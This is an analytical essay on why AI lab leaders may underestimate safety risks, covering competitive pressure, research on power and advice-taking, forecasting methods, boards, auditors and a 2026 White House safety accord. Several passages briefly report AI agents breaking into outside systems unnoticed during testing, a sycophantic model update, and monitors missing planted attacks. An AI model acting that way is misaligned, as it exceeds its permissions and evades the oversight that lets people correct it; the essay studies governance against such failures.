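The public record fits this pattern fairly well. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of catastrophe of 10% or more and kept building. Marks said in Fortune that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The petition's signatories said no lab can slow down alone because competitive pressure is intense. In April 2025, Toner told Pillay in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* that on several occasions AI teams had to skip steps to launch before a competitor.

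Rivals have also taken business that companies refused on safety grounds. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

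Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. If the comparison held exactly, no lab would slow down alone. But OpenAI did slow down alone in August, and Anthropic held back Mythos without waiting for anyone else to show similar restraint.

A weaker version of the competition explanation still fits the evidence. It predicts that labs will slow down briefly, partially or when they are well ahead, because slowing down alone puts a lab at a disadvantage. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks for most of the training it affected. Anthropic withheld a model well ahead of its own previous best from public release but continued to use it for research. Axios noted in August that neither company had stopped.

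Competition between countries works in a similar way. Amodei told an audience in 2025 that building too fast risks losing control of AI, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. In September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because China would not pause. A lab leader who wants to slow down may therefore expect no help from the government, and that expectation could be realistic.

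### Commercial incentives

Commercial pressure should make a company least careful where care costs revenue, and more cautious when an accident would hurt its business. Optimism caused by power should make leaders underestimate risks even when no money is involved.

OpenAI's pause gives some support to the commercial explanation, because the company stopped research training but kept working on products for customers. Around the same time, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Fewer refusals could mean a less cautious model or just a more accurate one.

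Other evidence fits less well. In September 2026, Altman told Shontell, in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), that OpenAI's public share offering was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not take place until 2027. He also said he would be willing to defy investors if he had to stop AI development. The second statement is only a promise, but delaying a share offering can be expensive. Investors might have paid less for the shares soon after the breach, though, so waiting may also have been good business.

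The same problem affects most commercial explanations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several prominent safety staff had already left, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the breach. A chief executive who cared only about money might have paused training to keep staff and limit legal trouble. If both haste and caution can be profitable, citing the profit motive after the event explains very little. A better test would be to predict how a company will act when safety and revenue clearly conflict.

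### Strategic optimism

Leaders may sound more hopeful than they are because investors are listening. If so, their private estimates should be gloomier than their public ones, and what they say should depend on the audience. If power instead makes them overconfident, their private estimates should be too hopeful as well.

In 2026, if leaders erred at all, they were mostly underconfident about safety. Shortly before the planned share offerings, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He expected companies to have to slow releases so that their controls could catch up. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that "the risks are clearly here". Leaders trying to convince investors that safety is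 under control would be unlikely to say these things.

Companies can also issue warnings for strategic reasons, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. A summary on Stratechery's *Hugging Face* page dismissed Amodei's proposal to pace development as unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

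If hopeful and alarming public statements can both serve a company's interests, neither is strong evidence of what its leaders believe. Their remarks to colleagues would be better evidence. After the breach, several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents, which may eventually show what its executives thought before July.

### Private information

Leaders see unreleased models and test results that outsiders do not, so their confidence may be justified. If it is, employees who have seen the same evidence should mostly agree with them, and outsiders should move towards the leaders' view once the evidence becomes public.

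Knowledge of unreleased models explains some of the leaders' forecasts about capabilities, which turned out better than the experts' in 2026. It is a weaker explanation for their forecasts about safety. The employees who spoke to Mills also knew about these models and were more worried because of them. Evidence made public about the July breach made OpenAI look less careful, since it showed that staff had missed warnings.

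Private information has also made leaders more cautious. Before April 2026, only Anthropic and whoever it had told knew how good Mythos was at finding security flaws, and this knowledge led the company to hold the model back.

Leaders also do not always know what their own models can do. Forlini reports in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that after the July breach, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure all their abilities. Access to a model helps less when nobody knows which tests to run. Access may even do harm if executives take a long list of completed tests as proof that nothing important is missing, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

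### Trust in one's own company

The argument from competition also usually depends on the belief that the leader's own company will be more careful than whoever would otherwise win. Power could distort that belief even if the leader judges the overall danger accurately.

In the earlier example, suppose the leader thinks a rival's hasty release carries a 10% risk, her own hasty release carries 2%, and her own release after waiting carries 1%. If the rival has a 90% chance of going first when she waits, the risk of waiting is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1%, or 9.1%. Racing therefore looks safer by about seven percentage points. But if her own hasty release is really as dangerous as the rival's, racing carries a 10% risk and waiting is slightly safer.

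Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Pillay she found it odd that some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems but not brilliant enough to escape their controls. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, feared that some were "falling prey to wishful thinking" about controlling superintelligence. Both remarks describe something like an illusion of control, but neither critic offered evidence that power causes it. Both spoke in 2025, before the breach and the pauses.

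Altman's statements since then and OpenAI's new monitoring suggest less confidence in the company's control over its models. Anthropic's decision in August to carry on is a better possible example of leaders trusting their own company too much. Its leaders had a long report to support them, and their safeguards may have been as good as they thought. They could check their judgement by asking whether they would have accepted the same report, with the same incidents in it, from OpenAI.

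## Advice, accountability and forecasting methods as correctives

Colleagues who know better could correct an executive who trusts the company's safeguards too much, but only if the executive listens. In experiments, people who feel powerful listen less to advice. A company could also require leaders to explain their estimates, hold them accountable for accuracy, or replace their intuition with records of past projects or the combined views of staff. Several of these methods improve forecasts in general, but researchers have seldom tested them on people with power.

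### How power affects the use of advice

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, report four studies. In three of them, participants estimated a quantity, saw someone else's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

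If a manager expects a project to take 10 months, her adviser says 20, and she settles on 12, she has given the advice a weight of 0.2. When two people are equally good judges and neither knows who is closer, a weight of 0.5 is usually best, because averaging cancels some of their errors. Most people give advice less weight than that, whether or not they have power.

In one of the experiments, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Each then wrote about having power, lacking power or what they had eaten recently, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before seeing the advice.

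| Group | Confidence | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| High power | 4.32 | 0.19 |
| Neutral | 3.96 | 0.26 |
| Low power | 3.90 | 0.28 |

The neutral group was close to the low-power group, so the difference came mainly from remembering power. The high-power group's first guesses were no more accurate than the others', so they had no good reason to be more confident.

The advice in that experiment was always correct, so people who ignored it were bound to do worse. In their last study, See and colleagues therefore asked 126 students to guess tuition fees at seven universities and gave them real estimates by earlier participants, some good and some bad. Students who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and their final estimates were off by $10,015 on average. Those who had written about lacking power gave it a weight of 0.25 and were off by $8,748.

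This evidence of harm is weaker than it looks, because the difference in final error could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The evidence is stronger when we compare each student's accuracy with what they would have achieved by always averaging. The high-power group fell short of that by $1,542 and the low-power group by $498 (p = 0.013). But when the answer and the advice are $10,000 apart, a difference of 0.06 in the weight given to advice moves the answer by only $600, so ignoring advice probably explains only some of the gap in accuracy.

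See's team also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. They averaged 28 years old and seven direct reports, so few could have been senior executives. They rated their own power over matters such as pay and hiring, and about four co-workers each rated how open they were to colleagues' input. Those with more power took slightly less advice. The simple correlation was only −0.09, which could easily be chance, and the link was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person, and whether they considered the person a good leader. Even then, power explained only about 1% of the differences in advice taking.

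*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found much larger effects with a similar writing task, and also varied the adviser's skill. In one experiment, participants guessed the value of coins in jars, and some learned that their adviser had practised ten times with feedback. In another, they guessed people's weight from photographs, and the adviser was either an average performer or in the top 5%. The table gives the share of judgements in which participants ignored the advice completely.

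| Adviser | High power | Low power |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, no practice | 68% | 23% |
| Coins, practised | 76% | 9% |
| Weights, average performer | 53% | 31% |
| Weights, top 5% | 56% | 7% |

People who remembered lacking power paid more attention to better advisers, while people who remembered having it did not. Tost and her co-authors concluded that powerful people feel competitive towards experts, which makes them surer of their own answers. In the last experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power and learned they would later compete or cooperate with their adviser. Those expecting to compete ignored the top-performing advisers 39% of the time, compared with 15% for those expecting to cooperate.

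These results warrant caution. Harvard dismissed Francesca Gino, one of the three authors, in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star* (2025). Washington Examiner's *Harvard revokes tenure from professor for first time in eight decades* reports that the university's investigation had found research misconduct in four papers. The allegations concerned research on dishonesty, not on advice. The Many Co-Authors project asks Gino's collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from and publishes their answers without checking them.

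The size of the effect in the coin experiment by Tost's team is another reason for caution. The two groups' weights on advice were 0.14 and 0.63, a gap more than five times as large as the one See's team found with a very similar task. See's results, which do not involve Gino, are a safer guide. They suggest that power makes people take somewhat less advice rather than ignore it.

### Safety teams that can only advise

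OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision, so the group's influence depends on how much weight the leadership gives its advice. Suppose a chief executive thinks a release carries a 2% risk of serious harm, the safety team thinks 6%, and the company's limit is 3%. If the executive gave the advice as much weight as See's neutral group did, she would raise her estimate to 3.06% and hold the model back. If she gave it only as much weight as the high-power group did, she would raise her estimate to 2.75% and release the model. Averaging the two original estimates would give 4%.

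Power changes the decision here only because the numbers are close to the limit. The neutral group already gave advice a weight 0.24 below the ideal of 0.5, and power added less than 0.08 to that shortfall. About three quarters of the shortfall therefore comes from ordinary reluctance to take advice, which a lab would still face if its leader felt no more powerful than anyone else.

These experiments also differ from a real safety review in ways that could matter a great deal. Participants received only a number from a stranger, whereas a safety team can show its test results and argue its case. On the other hand, participants gained nothing by ignoring the advice, while a chief executive who accepts a safety team's advice may lose months of sales.

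Some advice never reaches the leader. *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by the same three researchers, Tost, Gino and Larrick, reports that leaders who felt powerful dominated discussion, so their teams communicated less and performed worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position. Gino's involvement calls for the same caution, but it is easy to picture a junior researcher at a lab keeping quiet about doubts over a safeguard after the chief executive has spent ten minutes praising it.

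A lab could reduce both problems by having the safety team write down its estimate before the executive gives one. See's team suggested that people might follow advice more closely if they heard it before forming their own view, but did not test this. The executive could also treat the safety team as partners in a launch rather than opponents, since competition seems to make advice less welcome. Taking advice need not damage the executive's reputation. In See's survey, co-workers rated people who took advice as much better leaders, though they may have given people they liked high ratings on everything.

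### Having to justify a decision

Another approach is to make leaders explain their reasoning to someone. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

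A chief executive who knows that the board wants an early launch can prepare arguments for one. If she doesn't know what the board wants, she has to prepare for objections of any kind, and may discover that some of them are good. But if she has already announced the date, she will probably look for ways to defend it.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which people who had to explain how they reached a decision gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to put more money into a failing project. They doubt that these benefits carry over to organisations, because employees know which procedures their company approves of and can follow them without thinking much, whereas experimenters usually hide what they regard as good reasoning. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated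 meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information.

An audience with unknown views would be hard to arrange at an AI lab, because a chief executive usually knows the directors well and may have helped to choose them. The lab could have her write down her reasons for a release before she learns which of several reviewers will question her. She would still need to respect the reviewers and believe that changing her mind would not embarrass her. Accountability could also work by making her feel responsible for the people a model might harm. In Anderson and Galinsky's research, a sense of responsibility reduced the effect of power.

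### Answering for accuracy

Leaders can answer for how they made a forecast or for whether it came true. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned about 1,850 people, who had all completed 90 minutes of training, to one of three kinds of accountability. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test and could update their estimates at any time.

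- Outcome accountability meant that only accuracy counted. Participants received a score whenever the answer to a question became known, about three times a month.
- Process accountability meant that accuracy did not count. Half of the score depended on habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to evidence. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated the participants' written reasons without seeing their names or probabilities.
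- Hybrid accountability gave equal weight to both.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated a Brier score. In their version, always forecasting 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, not 0.25, and lower is better. The outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew over time. However, the process group's explanations did more to improve the accuracy of other people's forecasts.

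In a separate comparison, forecasters who were accountable to no one scored 0.411, while those accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. This gap is larger but less reliable, because the two groups were not well matched.

An AI lab needs both benefits, since it wants its leaders to be right and its staff to be able to check the leaders' reasons. The tournament therefore supports something like the hybrid system. But the tournament's participants couldn't influence whether North Korea tested a missile, whereas a chief executive can make a safety forecast come true by lowering the standard for a finished safeguard. Someone who doesn't answer to her should set that standard in advance and later judge whether the company has met it.

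### Scoring probability forecasts

A score is only useful if forecasters cannot improve it by exaggerating. The Brier score passes this test. Suppose an executive privately thinks a safeguard has a probability *q* of being ready on time but reports *p*. On the simpler version of the scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the score she should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

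The second term does not depend on what she reports, and the first is zero only if *p* equals *q*, so she gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 60% but tells the board 90%, she worsens her expected score by 0.09. This removes the reward for sounding confident, as long as she cares more about the score than impressing the board.

Feedback may help forecasters become well calibrated. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* contrasts foreign policy experts, whom Tetlock found to be generally overconfident, with weather forecasters. When weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. They find out the next day whether it rained, but a lab leader may wait years to learn whether a safeguard was ready when she expected.

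A lab could shorten the wait by scoring smaller forecasts. Each quarter, its leaders might predict whether a round of testing will finish on time, or whether outside testers will break a new safeguard within a month. Five forecasts a quarter would give twenty a year. If a leader says 90% each time and only 14 of the 20 events happen, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone who was right 90% of the time would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Three successes in five forecasts would be much weaker evidence, because the same person would do that badly 8% of the time.

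Scoring a leader's forecasts would not necessarily make her less overconfident. The finance chiefs in the Duke survey saw every year whether stock market returns had fallen within their predicted ranges, and they hardly widened those ranges. But the board could still use the scores to adjust her forecasts. If events that a chief executive calls 90% likely have happened 70% of the time, directors can treat her next 90% forecast as closer to 70%, whether or not she agrees.

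### Starting from comparable projects

Reference-class forecasting, which starts from how long similar projects took, is one of the few correctives that researchers have tested on people who felt powerful. In Weick and Guinote's study of everyday activities, reminding these people of past completion times lengthened their estimates, but the result was only just statistically significant and nobody checked the estimates against actual completion times.

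Suppose a lab expects to need 12 months to prepare a safeguard. It finds ten finished projects of a similar kind, which overran their original estimates by these amounts:

0%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 75%, 100%, 150% and 250%

The median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth figures, so it is 45%. The corrected median forecast is 12 × 1.45, or 17.4 months. Applying the overruns to the lab's own estimate preserves whatever its planners know about the size of this job and corrects for their optimism.

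The same list gives a range. If the new project is similar to the other ten, its overrun is equally likely to fall below the smallest of theirs, above the largest, or in any one of the nine gaps between them. The lab can be about 82% (9/11) confident that the safeguard will take between 12 and 42 months (12 × 3.5). Leaving out the lowest and highest figures narrows the range to between 13.2 and 30 months, with 64% confidence. The chance of finishing within the original 12 months is about 1 in 11.

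These ranges are wide because data from ten such projects can't justify narrower ones. An executive who insists on 11 to 14 months would need to explain why this project is so much more predictable than the others.

The corrected forecast also shrinks the safety margin. Suppose the dangerous capability will arrive in 20 months. The original plan leaves eight months to spare, but the corrected median leaves only 2.6. Four of the ten overruns would make the safeguard late, so the lab faces roughly a 40% risk of having the capability without the safeguard, even though its best guess is that the safeguard will come first.

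The forecast depends heavily on which projects count as similar. A leader might leave out the two worst because they had "unusual problems", while a sceptic might add two that the lab abandoned.

| Comparison group | Corrected median | Share that would miss the 20-month date |
|---|---|---|
| Ten finished projects | 17.4 months | 40% |
| Without the two worst | 15.9 months | 25% |
| With two abandoned projects | 19.5 months | 50% |

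Whoever picks the group of past projects can therefore bring back the optimism the method was supposed to remove. It would be safer if someone other than the new project's leader chose them, and did so before looking up how late they were. Abandoned projects belong in the group if the new one could fail too.

Evidence that the method improves accuracy is mixed. In Buehler's computer assignment, it removed the average optimism but made individual forecasts no more accurate. Chang's training taught people to look for comparison groups, among many other things, yet the averaged forecasts of trained participants were no better than those of untrained ones (0.277 versus 0.269). Removing a bias that runs in one direction would still be valuable for a lab, because early safeguards do not make up for the danger of late ones.

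### Imagining failure in advance

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member privately writes down why. This lets people raise doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI could have asked its staff to imagine that it had withdrawn the update within a week and to explain what went wrong. Some staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, so there is a fair chance that one of them would have written it down.

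Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment could not show whether they were.

Thinking about failure may also do little to make predicted completion dates more accurate. Fewer than half of the thesis students in Buehler's study finished by even their worst-case dates. People can list many ways a project could fail and still underestimate how long it would take to recover from them. A premortem is probably more useful for finding a missing test than for setting a deadline. A lab should base its deadlines on how long similar projects took.

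### Internal prediction markets

A prediction market lets employees bet on what will happen. A company might issue a contract that pays $10 if a safeguard passes its tests by 1 June. A trading price of $3 implies roughly a 30% chance that it will pass by then. An engineer who knows about a serious delay can profit by selling, and if trading is anonymous, she does not have to contradict her boss in a meeting.

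Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company. The markets were more accurate than the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error as much as 25% lower. A 25% reduction would cut a typical error of six months to about 5.2 months, a useful but modest improvement.

Google's internal prediction market was too optimistic. Most of its traders were not executives, so optimism about a company can evidently spread well beyond the people who run it. The bias shrank over time, and more experienced and successful traders tended to bet against it. Traders in a new market at an AI lab might therefore share their leaders' hopes at first, when those hopes most need correcting.

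A prediction market on safety questions would have problems that one on sales doesn't. A winning bet on catastrophe is worthless if nobody is left to pay it, so the market would have to use smaller events, such as whether a monitoring system will miss a planted attack. Staff could also influence some results, and a few might be tempted to delay a safeguard they had bet against. Low stakes would reduce that temptation but also give people less reason to trade.

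The price can also affect the event. If it falls to $3 and the chief executive responds by doubling the safety team, the safeguard may be ready on time and the market will look wrong. To avoid this, the lab could run a separate contract for each option, such as keeping the current team or enlarging it, and cancel the bets on the option it does not choose.

### Use at AI labs

No frontier AI developer has publicly reported using comparison groups, premortems, scored forecasts or an internal market to set its own safety deadlines, though some may do so privately. Anthropic came closest to using a comparison group in its 2024 review, where it recorded that a round of evaluations had run three days late and changed the schedule in response. One project is a start, but a lab would need perhaps ten to calculate a range like the one above.

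A scored forecast would suit OpenAI, which expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but has given no date for adequate alignment or monitoring. Its leaders and its safety staff could each write down the probability that monitoring will be good enough by then, using a definition of "good enough" that neither group can change later. If the leaders gave 80% and the staff 40%, the company would know about the disagreement well before the deadline. The leaders could still ignore the lower figure, as they could any other advice, unless some other body had the authority to stop them.

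## Boards, outside auditors and law as limits on lab leaders

A chief executive can hear good advice, read a careful forecast and still release a dangerous model. Boards, auditors and governments could prevent this by constraining the decision itself. How well they do so depends on whether they see the evidence about the model, are independent of the leader and can stop a release.

In the earlier example, a lab should release a model only if its risk is below 4%. A chief executive deciding alone would wrongly release a model with a 6% risk about 16% of the time, and she would wrongly hold back one with a 2% risk equally often. Suppose a committee whose estimates are as good as hers gets a veto.

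| Committee's estimate | Releases the 6% model | Holds back the 2% model |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the chief executive | 16% | 16% |
| Errors partly shared with hers (correlation 0.5) | 6% | 25% |
| Errors independent of hers | 3% | 29% |

A veto is useless to a committee that knows only what the chief executive tells it. If the committee investigates for itself, it prevents most of the dangerous releases but also holds back more models that are safe.

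### Overconfident executives and independent boards

The best evidence that boards can restrain overconfident leaders comes from *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015), which used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules as a natural experiment. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, and the exchanges began to require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors.

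After the reforms, overconfident chief executives invested less, took less risk and paid higher dividends. Their acquisitions went better, and their companies had better operating results and higher market values. These changes did not appear among overconfident chief executives whose companies had already met the new rules.

That comparison is important because many executives may have become more careful after the scandals and stock market crash of the early 2000s. Suppose overconfident executives cut investment by 4% of assets at companies that had to change their boards, and by 1% at companies that did not. The 3-point difference would estimate the new directors' effect, though imperfectly, because companies without independent boards in 2002 may have differed from the others in ways that affected how they responded to the crash.

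Other research is less encouraging. Accounting researchers found that companies with overconfident chief executives continued to manage their reported earnings after the reforms, for instance by adjusting discretionary spending, so at least some of the improvement in operating results may have added no long-term value. An AI lab could similarly improve its score on a safety test without making its model much safer. There is also evidence that companies forced to add independent directors changed their other controls on the chief executive and did not outperform the market.

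Directors who work for shareholders may not want to remove all overconfidence. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents a model in which some overconfidence makes a company more valuable, because it offsets a cautious executive's reluctance to take worthwhile risks. In the model, the board fires only executives who are far too confident or far too timid. But shareholders bear only part of the harm if an AI system causes a disaster, so the level of confidence that benefits them may be too high for everyone else. The model also implies that overconfident chief executives spend too little on producing information, which would leave their boards with less evidence to judge them by.

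### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had no duty to maximise profit and had full legal power over the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

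The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they depended on staff who could leave. Staff also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's power came partly from his standing with employees and investors, which no company rule could take away. Sturm and Antonakis wanted their definition of power to include this kind of influence.

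The board also had trouble seeing what the company was doing, and directors cannot use their legal powers to delay a launch they don't know about. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dispute for the new board and concluded that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dispute is therefore not a clear case of a board trying to stop a dangerous release. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its rights, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

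Dismissing a chief executive is a drastic way to delay one model. A board that can veto a single release can block it without making staff choose between the chief executive and the board.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI now has such a veto. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company. Delaware's attorney general agreed to this arrangement with conditions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

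Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he is unlikely to share an executive's optimism about safeguards. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is sensible because outsiders cannot see how the committee deliberates.

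The committee is less independent in other ways. Altman sits on the foundation's board, and most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. A delay that lowered the share price would therefore leave the foundation with less to spend on charity.

Access to evidence may be the harder problem. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes that agents had broken into outside systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. A committee cannot act on an incident that staff have not noticed. The July breach happened during internal testing, so the power to halt releases would not have prevented it. To deal with such breaches, the committee would need to hear about alarms within hours and be able to stop a test.

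### Anthropic's trust and founder control

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board, but they do not approve model releases. If they thought the chief executive was taking too much risk, they would have to elect directors who agreed with them and wait for those directors to act.

The trust kept its role when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the founders' 50.1% of the general stockholder vote limits its power. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the required majority were 75%, the founders, voting together, would need only half of the other votes. Even if this never happens, the possibility may make trustees hesitate to oppose the founders.

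Becoming a listed company puts both a new check and a new pressure on a lab's leaders. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that companies with overconfident executives were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits, though less so after governance improved. Overconfident chief executives also seemed to moderate their behaviour after being sued. Anthropic's leaders now have a stronger reason to avoid promising investors more safety than they can deliver. But shareholders can also sue over a fall in the share price, which a long delay to a profitable model could cause.

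Other founders have more direct control. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has a majority at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both can replace directors who oppose them. The stock exchanges require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one person or group holds more than half the votes. The reform that Banerjee's team studied is therefore optional for companies whose leaders have the most secure power.

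At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes, but neither runs the company. Demis Hassabis answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and cannot outvote the board. Pichai and the board could therefore correct an overconfident forecast from the lab, but they might not, since they may be even keener than Hassabis to see a product launch.

### The White House Accord

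Outside auditors could give boards evidence that does not come through the chief executive. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

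- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories later agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

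The Accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The government's AI task force has told labs to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), but it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

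In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. If power makes leaders too optimistic, telling them to project optimism is poor advice.

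### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the agreement does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a lab's controls and then give them a favourable audit, or agree to examine so few risks that a good result means little. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the agreement does leave these terms undefined. Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warns that without rules, firms that do poor work will undercut those that do it properly.

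Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a critical audit could have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect their work. AI audits have no equivalent rules yet.

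An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much such rules can achieve. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe changing this for about half of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less.

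AI companies could copy most of this by paying into a fund from which an outside body hires the auditors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few groups can evaluate a frontier model. Repeating measurements would also be less conclusive than it is for a chimney, where two readings should be similar, because two good evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter proposing terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They ask that a company not own its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. They also ask that evaluators have the same access as senior risk staff, be able to speak directly to the board, and keep their funding after an unflattering report. These conditions would make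 evaluators fairly independent and well informed, but would not give them the power to stop a release.

### What auditors can see

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

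In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked experts about the plan, and they thought it could fail in several ways. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, said that a million documents are as useless as none if auditors cannot talk to staff. But he worried that auditors who had a desk at the company and were invited to Friday drinks would become friends with the people they should criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

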